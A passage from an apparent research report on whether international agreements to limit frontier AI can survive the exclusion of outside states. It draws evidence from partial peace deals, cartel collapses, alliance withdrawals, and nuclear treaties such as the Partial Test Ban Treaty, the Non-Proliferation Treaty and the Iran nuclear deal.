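How many countries have to cooperate also depends on how much computing power is dangerous, which nobody knows. By the same arithmetic, 260 H100s could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three months. Those chips would cost about $8 million at the 2025 prices Scher and colleagues give. Dozens of states and hundreds of companies could afford that, so outsiders could easily do what the draft forbids its parties to do. That wouldn't necessarily defeat the agreement, because its purpose is to prevent superintelligence and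 Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low.

As algorithms improve, an outsider would need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at California's threshold, which now needs 26,000 H100s, would need about 1,000 in three years and 12 in seven. The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips, though they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could do some of that research undetected.

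The trend may not continue for seven years, and it would probably slow if the leading laboratories stopped publishing or working. If it did continue, a halt that a handful of governments could enforce in its first year would later need the cooperation of almost every country with a few good researchers. A middle power's claim that a ban can't work without it could therefore become true during the ban, even if it was false at the start.

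## Do agreements that leave out important actors break down sooner?

No AI agreement has existed long enough to show how long such agreements last, so the evidence has to come from peace deals that did not include every rebel group, cartels that did not include every competitor, and states that left alliances and international organisations. In a study of 82 peace deals, violence was more likely to return when a rebel group stayed outside the deal, mostly because that group kept fighting. The study found no clear sign that the signatories turned on one another.

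### Peace with only some of the rebels

In *Partial Peace* (2008), Desirée Nilsson followed 82 peace agreements in 40 civil conflicts, using Uppsala Conflict Data Program records for 1989 to 2004. She counted peace as over when fighting between the government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year.

She measured both peace among the signatories and peace in the conflict as a whole. In Colombia, for example, the government signed an agreement with a rebel group called the EPL in 1991, and the two did not return to fighting at that level until 2004. Peace among the signatories therefore lasted 13 years. But FARC and the ELN, which had not signed, kept fighting, so peace in the conflict as a whole failed immediately.

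Nilsson used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the risk that peace will fail in a given year if it has lasted until then. She controlled for other factors, including the war's intensity, its length and the presence of peacekeepers. The table gives her estimates, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the ratios and test statistics she published. The intervals show the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data.

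| Comparison | Risk multiplied by | 95% interval | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting among signatories: partial deals against deals that every group signed | 0.75 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 29 |
| Fighting anywhere in the conflict: partial deals against deals that every group signed | 1.84 | 1.1 to 3.1 | 45 |
| Fighting by a rebel group: non-signatories against signatories | 2.00 | 1.3 to 3.1 | 62 |
| Fighting by a signatory: partial deals against other deals | 1.14 | 0.5 to 2.6 | 33 |
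| Fighting by a signatory: years when an outside group was fighting against other years | 1.05 | 0.4 to 2.7 | 33 |

The risk of renewed violence somewhere in the conflict was 84 per cent higher when a peace deal left out a rebel group. Groups that hadn't signed were twice as likely to fight as groups that had. But signatories were not significantly more likely to fight each other, even while an outside group was at war with the government.

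Nilsson's best estimate is that fighting by outsiders made almost no difference to the risk of peace breaking down among the signatories, but her data are also consistent with a doubling of that risk. They include only 33 failures, so fighting by outsiders would have had to multiply the risk by about 2.6 for the effect to be statistically significant. Her conclusion that exclusion does not affect the signatories' commitment to peace is therefore stronger than her evidence supports.

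Nilsson's explanation is that signatories take into account that excluded groups may keep fighting. The government and the rebel group that signs both know which other groups are still armed. If they sign anyway, they have probably decided that the deal is worth having even if the others fight on. The Philippine government, for example, made peace with the Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF) in 1996 while the Moro Islamic Liberation Front and Abu Sayyaf continued their wars. By Nilsson's measure, the MNLF kept the peace, although a faction that broke away from it did not.

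If she is right, the parties may have already allowed for the trouble an outsider warns it can cause when they signed the agreement. But her data cover who fought, not what the signatories expected, so other explanations fit equally well. For example, a government and its new partner may stay on good terms because they have a common enemy.

The 84 per cent figure may not be the effect of exclusion, because wars in which every group is willing to sign are probably easier to end. Nilsson acknowledges that such selection would be a problem if some underlying factor explained both why groups sign and why they keep the peace. Exhaustion with the war could easily be such a factor. Her data also leave out deals that nobody signed because the outsiders looked too dangerous. Partial deals might do much worse if governments signed them regardless of the danger.

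Two of her results weaken when she changes the model. The effect of exclusion on overall peace is no longer significant if she controls for the number of warring parties instead of separating two-party wars from the rest. The difference between signatories and non-signatories is no longer significant if she controls for power-sharing. She argues that power-sharing doesn't belong in that model because it is part of what a group gets by signing and may be why the group stops fighting. That is reasonable, but it implies that what a group receives may matter more than whether it signs.

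The threshold of 25 deaths is another problem, since a party can violate an agreement in many ways without killing anyone. Nilsson also counts every group that had not signed as "excluded", whether it refused or was never invited. Hamas, one of her examples, rejected the agreements between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. A group that refuses to sign because it wants to keep fighting will fight more than one that signs, but we can learn little from that about what would have happened if someone had invited a group that wanted to join.

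### The case for including everyone

Several scholars had argued for inclusion before Nilsson tested the idea. She quotes Fen Hampson, who wrote in 1996 that all the warring parties must be included in the negotiations, because those left out have a stronger incentive to turn to violence. Roy Licklider warned mediators in 2001 not to settle for an easy deal with moderates. Jeffrey Rubin gave the more limited advice that negotiators should try to include anyone who could disrupt the settlement, though he accepted that more parties would make agreement harder.

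The best-known idea in this literature is Stephen Stedman's 1997 concept of a *spoiler*. Spoilers are leaders or parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Stedman recognised that a spoiler could also be inside the agreement, signing it and then cheating. Including spoilers in an agreement doesn't stop them from cheating, and may even help them.

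Rwanda shows how badly a party left out of a peace agreement can damage it. The Arusha Accords of 1993, between the government and the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front, kept an extremist party called the CDR out of the planned transitional government. CDR members helped carry out the genocide that began in April 1994, when the war also resumed. Giving the CDR a seat might not have prevented the genocide, because extremists within the government also took part. Under Nilsson's method, the CDR would not count as an excluded party, because it wasn't a rebel group at war with the government.

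A 2019 study by Ghais, summarised by the peace-research organisation War Prevention Initiative, also supports inclusion. Ghais examined Chad and the Philippines, where governments had negotiated with one armed group and excluded another. Chad is the more useful comparison because both groups had the same grievances and goal. The included group reached a compromise with the government, while the excluded one went back to war.

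In the Philippines, one group launched an assault to protest its exclusion. This was probably the 2013 attack on the city of Zamboanga by a faction of the MNLF, while the government was negotiating with the MILF. If so, it complicates Nilsson's example of a lasting partial peace, because the attack came after her data end in 2004. Some of the people included in the 1996 agreement took up arms again when they were left out of its successor.

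Ghais's two cases support Nilsson's finding that excluded groups fight. They also suggest that exclusion itself can motivate violence, a motive that Nilsson's statistics can't distinguish from a group's prior wish to continue the war. The cases don't show that exclusion makes the signatories fight one another.

Actors with no power to disrupt a settlement may also matter. In *Anchoring the Peace* (2012), Nilsson found that peace agreements were 64 per cent less likely to fail if they included civil society groups, such as churches and women's organisations. These groups have no armies, so the difference can't come from persuading them to stop fighting. They may make an agreement more legitimate, or governments may be more willing to include them when peace is already likely to last.

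### What ends a cartel

A cartel is an agreement among competing firms to keep prices high, often by limiting how much each sells. Courts don't usually enforce such agreements, and every member could earn more for a while by secretly selling extra. A firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without limiting its own sales, much as a state outside an AI agreement might benefit from others' restraint.

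In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed economists' research on why cartels end. Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. In case studies of 19 industries, the most common cause of collapse was entry by outside producers, which ended just over a third of cartel episodes. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter, and war or legal action another quarter. Cheating, which economists had tended to expect to destroy cartels since George Stigler's work in 1964, ended fewer than 10 per cent.

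Entry comes first partly because Levenstein and Suslow list cheating and bargaining separately. Together, these two causes from inside the cartel ended about as many episodes as entry did. In four other samples, which they took from earlier studies by Eckbo, Griffin and Suslow, cheating and disagreement ended at least as many cartels as entry and substitute products did:

| Sample | Episodes | Cheating and disagreement | Entry and substitute products | External shocks |
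|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, sample 1 | 23 | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| Eckbo, sample 2 | 29 | 59% | 41% | – |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 16% | 42% |

Griffin sometimes listed more than one cause for a cartel's end, so his percentages add up to more than 100. In Suslow's sample, the Second World War was the largest single cause, and antitrust action accounts for most of the rest.

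Inside and outside causes are also hard to separate. If a cartel invited a new producer to join and the members then couldn't agree on its share, Levenstein and Suslow counted the collapse as a bargaining failure, even though the dispute arose only because the newcomer had appeared.

The internal and external causes of a cartel's breakdown also tend to arise at different stages. Members sometimes find bargaining easier as they learn to work together, but outsiders become more likely to enter the market over time because they have longer to respond to the high price. A cartel that has survived its early disputes may therefore still be vulnerable to new competitors.

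*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a later study by Levenstein and Suslow (2010), covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Almost 80 per cent ended when antitrust authorities intervened. About a sixth had already broken up because of cheating or growing competition from outside. One of these was the vitamin B6 cartel, whose members gave up in 1994 after Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993. These proportions describe only cartels that the authorities caught, which may differ from the rest.

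Outside competition can also cause a collapse that looks like the result of a member's betrayal. Monsanto, a large and growing producer of the feed additive methionine, refused to join that industry's cartel, so the cartel had little effect on prices and was hardly worth keeping. Rhône-Poulenc, a member already in legal trouble over vitamins, told the authorities about the methionine cartel in return for leniency. It did not mention another cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. Levenstein and Suslow infer that Rhône-Poulenc gave up the unprofitable agreement and protected the profitable one.

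An excluded firm can also end a cartel by complaining about it. A cartel of insulated heating pipe makers tried to drive a Swedish competitor, Powerpipe, out of business. Powerpipe complained to the European Commission, which investigated and fined the members. The complaint was far more effective than most objections to AI agreements could be, because a regulator with power over every member was willing to act.

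Some internal features helped these cartels last. About a third had agreed in advance how to compensate members when sales departed from the plan, and these were significantly less likely to collapse on their own. Cartels that punished members for cheating were more likely to collapse, probably because punishment was often a sign of deeper disagreement about the terms. The number of members made no significant difference.

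### When states leave alliances and organisations

States often form military alliances with a particular outsider in mind, usually a country they fear. Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun found in *Terminating Alliances* (2007) that members were more likely to break an alliance, in violation of its terms, after a member's power or domestic political institutions changed, or after a member formed a new alliance. The main causes were therefore changes among the members, although a new alliance also involves an outsider that a member has chosen to work with.

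Estimates of how reliable alliances are depend heavily on whether researchers check what each treaty required. An early estimate was that states honoured their commitments in only about a quarter of the cases in which war tested an alliance. Leeds, Long and Mitchell checked the treaty terms in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) and found that states kept their promises about three quarters of the time. An agreement can clearly survive an outsider's hostility, which in an alliance may be what keeps the members together.

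Withdrawal from international organisations is also common. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 488 exits since 1914. They find that exits are often strategic, costly and temporary, and that states often use them to try to change the institution. Statistical studies link withdrawals mainly to members' diverging preferences and to earlier exits by other states, though researchers disagree about the role of nationalism.

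Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals generally do not lead to an organisation's death, although the departure of founding members can hasten it. An organisation seems more likely to survive when economically powerful states leave, often because it reforms or the state comes back. The United States is both a founder and an economic power in many organisations, so these findings conflict on whether an American exit would make an organisation more or less likely to survive.

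Many organisations also survive without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray classified international economic organisations by how active they were. Only about half were alive, and more than a third were "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress towards their goals. For AI agreements, this is called inadequacy, and counting withdrawals would miss it.

These findings concern members that leave, so they don't show whether an organisation suffers when some states never join. They also give little reason to expect a bilateral agreement to survive a withdrawal. A large organisation can lose a member and continue, but the US-China incident channel would end if either government stopped using it.

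### Why a party might leave an AI agreement

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that can report or restrict their own use, offer a simple model of when one of two great powers would break an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power. If one secretly breaks it, the other eventually finds out and they race to build advanced AI. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing is worth nothing. There is a probability *d* that the race ends in a catastrophe that is also worth nothing to both. If there is no catastrophe, the power that broke the agreement first wins with probability *p*. Neither has a reason to break it if

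$$W(1-d)p < 1$$

In the example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The agreement is stable as long as the first government to break it would have less than about a 74 per cent chance of winning. Detecting a breach quickly helps because it keeps that chance close to 50 per cent. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how much each government values winning.

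Aarne and Petrie also give a threshold for *d* above which the agreement is stable whatever the chance of winning. Their own inequality puts it at 1 − 1/*W*, but they mistakenly state it as 1/*W*. The two formulas agree only when *W* is 2. If winning were worth 4, under their stated rule the agreement would be stable with any risk of catastrophe above 25 per cent, whereas the inequality requires a risk above 75 per cent.

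The design of the chips also matters. If the agreement relies on detecting violations, both powers keep chips that they could immediately use for forbidden work, so a race would start quickly if the agreement broke down. Chips that block forbidden work make cheating harder, but a power that found a way around the block could gain a large lead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

The model has no outsiders, but one is easy to add. Suppose a third country has a probability *q* of building the forbidden system and destroying the value of the agreement, but would have no chance if the two great powers were racing. Keeping the agreement is then worth only 1 − *q*. With the original numbers and a *q* of 20 per cent, the agreement is stable only if the first power to break it would have less than a 59 per cent chance of winning. With a *q* of one third, the limit falls to 49 per cent,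 so a power would break the agreement for a 50 per cent chance of winning.

If both governments believed that *q* was a third, they probably wouldn't sign. The danger is greater if they sign thinking it is 5 per cent and later conclude that it is a third. Parties can allow for an outsider they know about, but not for one whose strength they badly underestimate, which fits both Nilsson's explanation and the vitamin cartel.

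In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when the parties to a cap on training compute should be able to relax it or leave. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often parties leave. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, that some much weaker developers have not, and that no party can shut down another's chips. Finke thinks the parties would then comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations.

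Finke considers some reasons for leaving an agreement that have nothing to do with outsiders. A government may change its mind about the risks or benefits of AI, perhaps faster than it would in other areas of policy. Parties may also disagree about when AI has become safe enough to relax the cap. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke acknowledges that a fixed term has a weakness, because developers who expect the cap to expire can spend the five years preparing to expand.

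He also recommends letting a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, largely because a non-signatory might catch up. If no non-signatory could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so a party that saw an outsider start building could leave in time to stay ahead. Most of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison require longer notice, and the MIRI draft requires 12 months.

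A short notice period protects the parties from outsiders but makes it harder for them to trust each other. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If China gave notice, the United States would probably start preparing to race immediately, so a single withdrawal could end the agreement before the four-month notice period was over. Under a clause like Finke's, a party that wanted to leave for other reasons could also use an excluded government's boast of being close to the frontier as a pretext, whether or not the boast was true. Finke notes that states have disputed whether earlier withdrawals from treaties were legitimate.

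### How far the comparisons apply

The peace agreements Nilsson studied are most like AI agreements whose benefits don't depend on outsiders. Peace between the Philippine government and the MNLF saved lives even while Abu Sayyaf was fighting, so both had a reason to maintain it. Similarly, the United States and China can warn each other about accidents whatever France does. But the parties to a ban on a dangerous system have little reason to continue it once an outsider is about to build that system. Nilsson's finding that signatories mostly ignored fighting by outsiders is therefore reassuring about a channel for accident warnings, but it is much weaker evidence about a ban.

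Cartels are a better guide than peace deals to a limit on AI development. Under either a cartel or an AI limit, when members hold back, outsiders gain more by expanding, and their expansion gives members less reason to keep holding back. But a cartel can still profit when it controls most of a market, whereas a weakest-link ban fails completely if one outsider succeeds. Barriers to entry matter in both cases. Levenstein and Suslow describe American salt producers who repeatedly formed cartels in the nineteenth century. Each cartel collapsed within a year or two because new producers could enter the market so easily. Starting to make frontier AI is much harder, at least while a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. If those barriers fell, the history of cartels would be more worrying for an AI agreement than the history of peace deals.

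Antitrust authorities end cartels at a high rate, but that rate doesn't apply to an AI agreement between the United States and China, because no authority has the power over them that the European Commission has over a pipe manufacturer. An excluded state can complain to the UN, but either country could veto action by the Security Council.

Excluded rebels also differ from excluded states in that most of Nilsson's non-signatories were already at war when the others signed, and could defeat the wider peace just by continuing to fight. No middle power is known to have trained a frontier model, so France or India would have to start something expensive and difficult to defeat a ban. The doubled risk of fighting among non-signatories is therefore probably a poor guide to how often an excluded middle power would build a forbidden system. It may be a better guide for a company like Mistral, which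 is already developing models.

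## Were excluded states right about earlier arms agreements?

States outside earlier nuclear agreements were often right that the agreements would achieve less than their parties hoped. They were worse at foreseeing how the agreements would end, and some helped cause the failure they had predicted. This section compares the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015.

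### Predicting a failure and causing it

Suppose a neighbour says that your fence won't last the winter, and it falls down in January. If the posts were rotten, his prediction suggests that he is a good judge of fences. If he pushed it over, his prediction was just as accurate, but it gives you no reason to trust his opinion of your roof.

A critic's prediction that an agreement will fail can come true in two ways. The critic may have found a real defect in the text, which the parties could repair. Or the critic may cause the failure itself, in which case better drafting won't help and the parties have to win the critic over or stop it. The parties should take both kinds of prediction seriously while the agreement is new, but only the critic who found a defect has shown any skill at forecasting. A state that often wrecks agreements will have a good record of predicting their collapse, but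 its opinion of an agreement it can't affect may be worthless.

Most failures have several causes, so judging an outsider's influence requires asking what would have happened without it. Suppose a party would leave an agreement with probability 0.7 if nobody lobbied it and 0.85 if an outsider did, and that lobbying never persuades a party to stay. If the party leaves after being lobbied, the probability that the lobbying made the difference is (0.85 − 0.7)/0.85, or about 18 per cent. If the probability of leaving without lobbying were only 0.3, the figure would be about 65 per cent. Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real agreement, but the example shows why proving that an outsider lobbied isn't enough to establish that it caused the result.

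### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in Moscow that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, mainly because the three countries could not agree on inspections. China and France did not take part in the negotiations.

Beijing attacked the treaty on 31 July, before anyone had signed it. Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963), a hostile source that quotes the Chinese statement at some length, reports that Beijing called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". The Chinese government complained that the three powers were consolidating their nuclear monopoly and predicted that the treaty would not restrain American preparations for nuclear war. It also sought to be included by proposing a conference of all the world's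 heads of government. According to the text in Peking Review (1963), the conference would discuss destroying all nuclear weapons and, as one of the first measures, ending all tests, including underground ones.

A week later China's envoy in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, told the American ambassador that the treaty allowed the nuclear race to continue and increased the danger of nuclear war. He added that nobody could settle a major international question without China. The ambassador reported the conversation in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963).

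Charles de Gaulle, the French president, made a similar prediction. According to Time's *Cold War*, he said that the treaty could neither remove the danger of nuclear war nor slow the arms race, and that France intended to go on equipping itself with the weapons that other powers had. By 7 October 1963, when the French foreign ministry sent its embassies the *Dépêche circulaire à tous les postes diplomatiques sur les expériences atomiques françaises*, France had adopted a programme of tests in the Pacific and expected a campaign against the tests.

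China and France were excluded at first, but the treaty was open to every state, and both soon refused to join. The United States told its ambassador in Warsaw to urge China to reconsider. It tried harder with France, but de Gaulle refused even after Kennedy asked him, in *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, to keep the French position open while the two governments examined the problems. The letter also mentioned possible American nuclear assistance, in wording Kennedy deliberately kept vague, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*.

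On the arms race, China and France were right. The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up as follows:

| State | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |
| France | 9 | 201 |
| China | 0 | 45 |

The three original parties carried out 591 tests before 1964 and 1,199 afterwards. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), which announced China's first test, claimed that events had fully proved China's point, because the United States had conducted several dozen underground tests in little more than a year.

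This prediction was correct but easy to make, since the treaty openly permitted underground tests. The Soviet government didn't deny it, replying that the treaty had never restricted American underground tests or stockpiles, "so nothing new has occurred". The reply is preserved in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. In September the Soviet government conceded that a ban on all tests would have been better, according to a text on the Marxists Internet Archive (1963). Even Pakistan, which was about to sign, planned to say that the treaty would become "empty and worthless" unless further steps followed, according to a document held by the University of Maryland. China and France both wanted their own arsenals, so their agreement with each other adds little support for the prediction. But a signatory had made the same argument, and anyone could check it against the treaty's text.

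The argument was also fair. In the treaty's preamble, the parties say they seek to end all nuclear tests and the arms race. The critics were judging the treaty by its stated aims, and by that standard it was inadequate for decades.

The preamble also states a desire to end radioactive contamination, and the treaty did much better on that goal. None of the three original parties has tested in the atmosphere since signing. TASS dates the last such test by any of them to June 1963. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. All 23 of China's atmospheric tests came after the treaty. France had carried out only nine tests of any kind by the end of 1963, so at least 41 of its 50 atmospheric tests also came after the treaty. The two refusers therefore carried out at least 64 atmospheric tests after the treaty, compared with 455 by the three parties before they stopped.

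France and China themselves partly defeated the treaty from outside with those 64 tests. Fallout adds up, as carbon emissions do, so their tests reduced the treaty's benefit without cancelling it.

If China's complaint about monopoly was a forecast that the three powers would keep theirs, China itself helped to prove it wrong. It exploded a bomb 14 months after the signing and said its aim was to break the monopoly. China's forecast about its own weapons was more accurate, and the parties would have done well to believe it. Taiwan Review reports that in July 1963 Beijing expected to have nuclear weapons "in the not too distant future", while the American negotiator Averell Harriman relayed Nikita Khrushchev's opinion that China would need "a long, long time" to acquire a nuclear capacity of any importance. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967.

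It is less clear that China wanted the total ban it proposed. In 1963 its list of first measures included an end to all testing. In 1964, once it had a bomb, it proposed starting with a promise not to use nuclear weapons, which would have let it continue testing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, a later official summary, describes the 1963 proposals in detail but leaves out the word "fraud", so someone who relied on it would mistake an angry objection for a disarmament plan.

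Governments agreed on a ban covering underground tests in 1996. This time China took part in the negotiations throughout and signed immediately after the United States, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. China had carried out its last test eight weeks earlier. Thirty years later, the comprehensive ban is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not done so or, in Russia's case, have revoked their ratification.

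Yet testing has almost stopped. The Arms Control Association counts ten tests since 1996, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed the comprehensive ban. On 14 January 2026 the current period without a nuclear explosion became the longest since 1945, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (2026). It may not last, because both the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. We cannot tell whether China was right that the treaty would increase the danger of nuclear war. No nuclear war followed, but the treaty could still have raised the risk.

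In Time's *France*, de Gaulle also compares asking states that couldn't test a bomb to sign the ban with asking someone not to swim the English Channel. More than a hundred states have kept the treaty, but most of them would never have tested a bomb anyway, so the treaty's real achievement is the restraint of the few that could have.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

American officials had considered whether they could leave China out of their next agreement too. The U.S. State Department's *Draft Position Paper* accepts that Washington could not reach a non-proliferation agreement with Moscow in the foreseeable future if it made Chinese participation a precondition.

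The treaty that resulted recognises five nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. China qualified as one of the five because it had tested a device in 1964. India lacked this status and could not gain it by testing later.

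India refused to join the treaty. It belonged to the Geneva committee that negotiated it, and had helped sponsor a 1965 UN resolution calling for balanced obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. When the draft reached the UN General Assembly's First Committee in May 1968, India's representative, Azim Husain, objected that it stopped weapons from spreading to new states without restricting the states that already had them, and that it preserved those states' special status. India's delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, had gone further in earlier debates. He argued that existing arsenals caused weapons to spread to new states, so nobody could stop the spread without also tackling the arsenals.

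The complaint that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminates was true and still is, but that didn't mean the treaty would fail. Many members joined because they preferred an unequal treaty to living among nuclear-armed neighbours.

India's forecast about disarmament looks more accurate at some dates than at others. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature, about 70,000 in 1986 and about 12,000 by 2025. In 1986 India appeared to be completely right. Arsenals have since shrunk a great deal, but mostly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War, and none of the five has disarmed. India was broadly correct that the treaty would be inadequate, and its refusal to sign was not the cause, since the arms race between the two largest powers would have continued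 if it had signed.

Trivedi's stronger claim was much less accurate. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty has about 190 parties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Several parties cheated, including Iraq and Libya, and South Africa built six bombs before dismantling them and joining. Even so, the great majority of non-nuclear states kept their promise, although the nuclear states were slow to keep theirs. Some would never have wanted a bomb, and others had the protection of an American or Soviet ally, so the treaty wasn't the only reason. But a forecaster who believed Trivedi in 1968 would have expected far more nuclear states than there are.

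Where the treaty did fail to prevent proliferation, India was partly responsible. Of the four nuclear-armed states outside the original five, one is India and another, Pakistan, armed itself largely against India. Pakistan began its programme in 1972, after losing a war with India, and the programme became more urgent when India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, which India described as peaceful. India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan tested about two weeks later.

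India's refusal to sign the treaty limited its access to nuclear technology, which suppliers restricted after 1974. Most of those restrictions lasted until 2008. India's willingness to accept them shows how much it valued the freedom to build a bomb, with a nuclear-armed China across a border where the two had fought in 1962. It doesn't show that India expected the treaty to fail, because a state that wanted the bomb for its own security would have refused to sign even a treaty that was certain to succeed.

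### The Iran nuclear deal, 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment in return for the lifting of sanctions. Under the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. That level is enough for a power station but far below the roughly 90 per cent that weapons usually require. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the states most worried about an Iranian bomb, took no part in the negotiations.

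Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress on 3 March 2015 that the deal then being negotiated "paves Iran's path to the bomb". He said that Iran would keep most of its nuclear facilities and so might cheat, as North Korea had. Or, he said, Iran might comply until the main limits expired, after which it could lawfully build an enrichment industry large enough to make many bombs quickly. He also predicted a nuclear arms race in the Middle East.

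Gulf governments were more careful in public. Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former head of Saudi intelligence, told the BBC in the same month that Saudi Arabia would want whatever rights Iran received. He was both predicting that enrichment would spread and threatening that Saudi Arabia would help spread it. King Salman still publicly supported the finished deal in September 2015, but his government welcomed the American withdrawal in 2018. Saudi Arabia depends on American protection, so its approval in 2015 was poor evidence of what it thought.

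The prediction that Iran would cheat was mostly wrong for the first three years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal, repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and corrected this by shipping some abroad. On 9 May 2018, the day after Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iran was still implementing it.

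Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year while Washington restored sanctions. It then exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019 and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, it had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. In August the three European parties triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in September over Russian and Chinese objections. Iran declared in October that the deal's restrictions had ended, and at the start of 2026 no part of the deal was in operation.

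The Iran nuclear deal broke down among its parties, and the United States was the first to leave. Netanyahu had pushed hard for the withdrawal. On 30 April 2018, eight days before it, he presented files that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran, and Trump cited them when he announced his decision. Later that year, Israeli television broadcast a recording in which Netanyahu said that Israel had persuaded Trump to leave the deal.

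But Netanyahu had reason to exaggerate his influence. Trump had promised in his 2016 campaign to dismantle the deal, and Republicans in Congress had opposed it almost unanimously in 2015. By the spring of 2018, Trump had replaced his secretary of state and national security adviser, who favoured staying in, with two opponents of the deal. The withdrawal was probably quite likely even without Netanyahu, so by the arithmetic above, his lobbying may well not have been decisive. It is more plausible that years of Israeli pressure strengthened American opposition than that one presentation changed the president's mind.

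Netanyahu's defenders say that events proved him right. The deal left Iran with the knowledge and equipment to approach weapons grade within a few years, as he had warned. The files showed that Iran had preserved the records of an earlier weapons programme while denying that it had existed. Inspectors later detected traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared, and in June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate inspection obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that a deal with a dishonest government was always going to fail, and that leaving early only made the problem arrive sooner.

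Supporters of the deal answer that its critics destroyed it and then used the results as evidence against it. Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent only after the United States left the deal, and the files dealt mostly with work that had stopped in 2003. The limits on enrichment that Netanyahu expected Iran to wait out were due to last until January 2031.

The supporters have the better case on what happened up to 2018, because inspectors looked for the cheating that Netanyahu predicted and did not find it. His other warning, that Iran would comply and then build up lawfully, remains untested because the deal did not survive long enough. That may have been his best argument, since the expiry dates were in the text and the parties' only answers were that they could negotiate again before 2031 and that Iran would still be bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His forecast of a regional arms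 race has not come true. No other state in the region is known to have acquired nuclear weapons since 2015, though Saudi Arabia still wants the right to enrich uranium.

Netanyahu's objections in 2015 would have helped a forecaster predict that the Iran nuclear deal would collapse. But his reasons would have led the forecaster to expect Iran to breach it first, when the first breach was the United States' withdrawal in 2018.

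### The INF Treaty, 1987

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles broke down partly because of China, which was not a party and apparently never predicted that the treaty would fail. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. China could still build as many as it liked.

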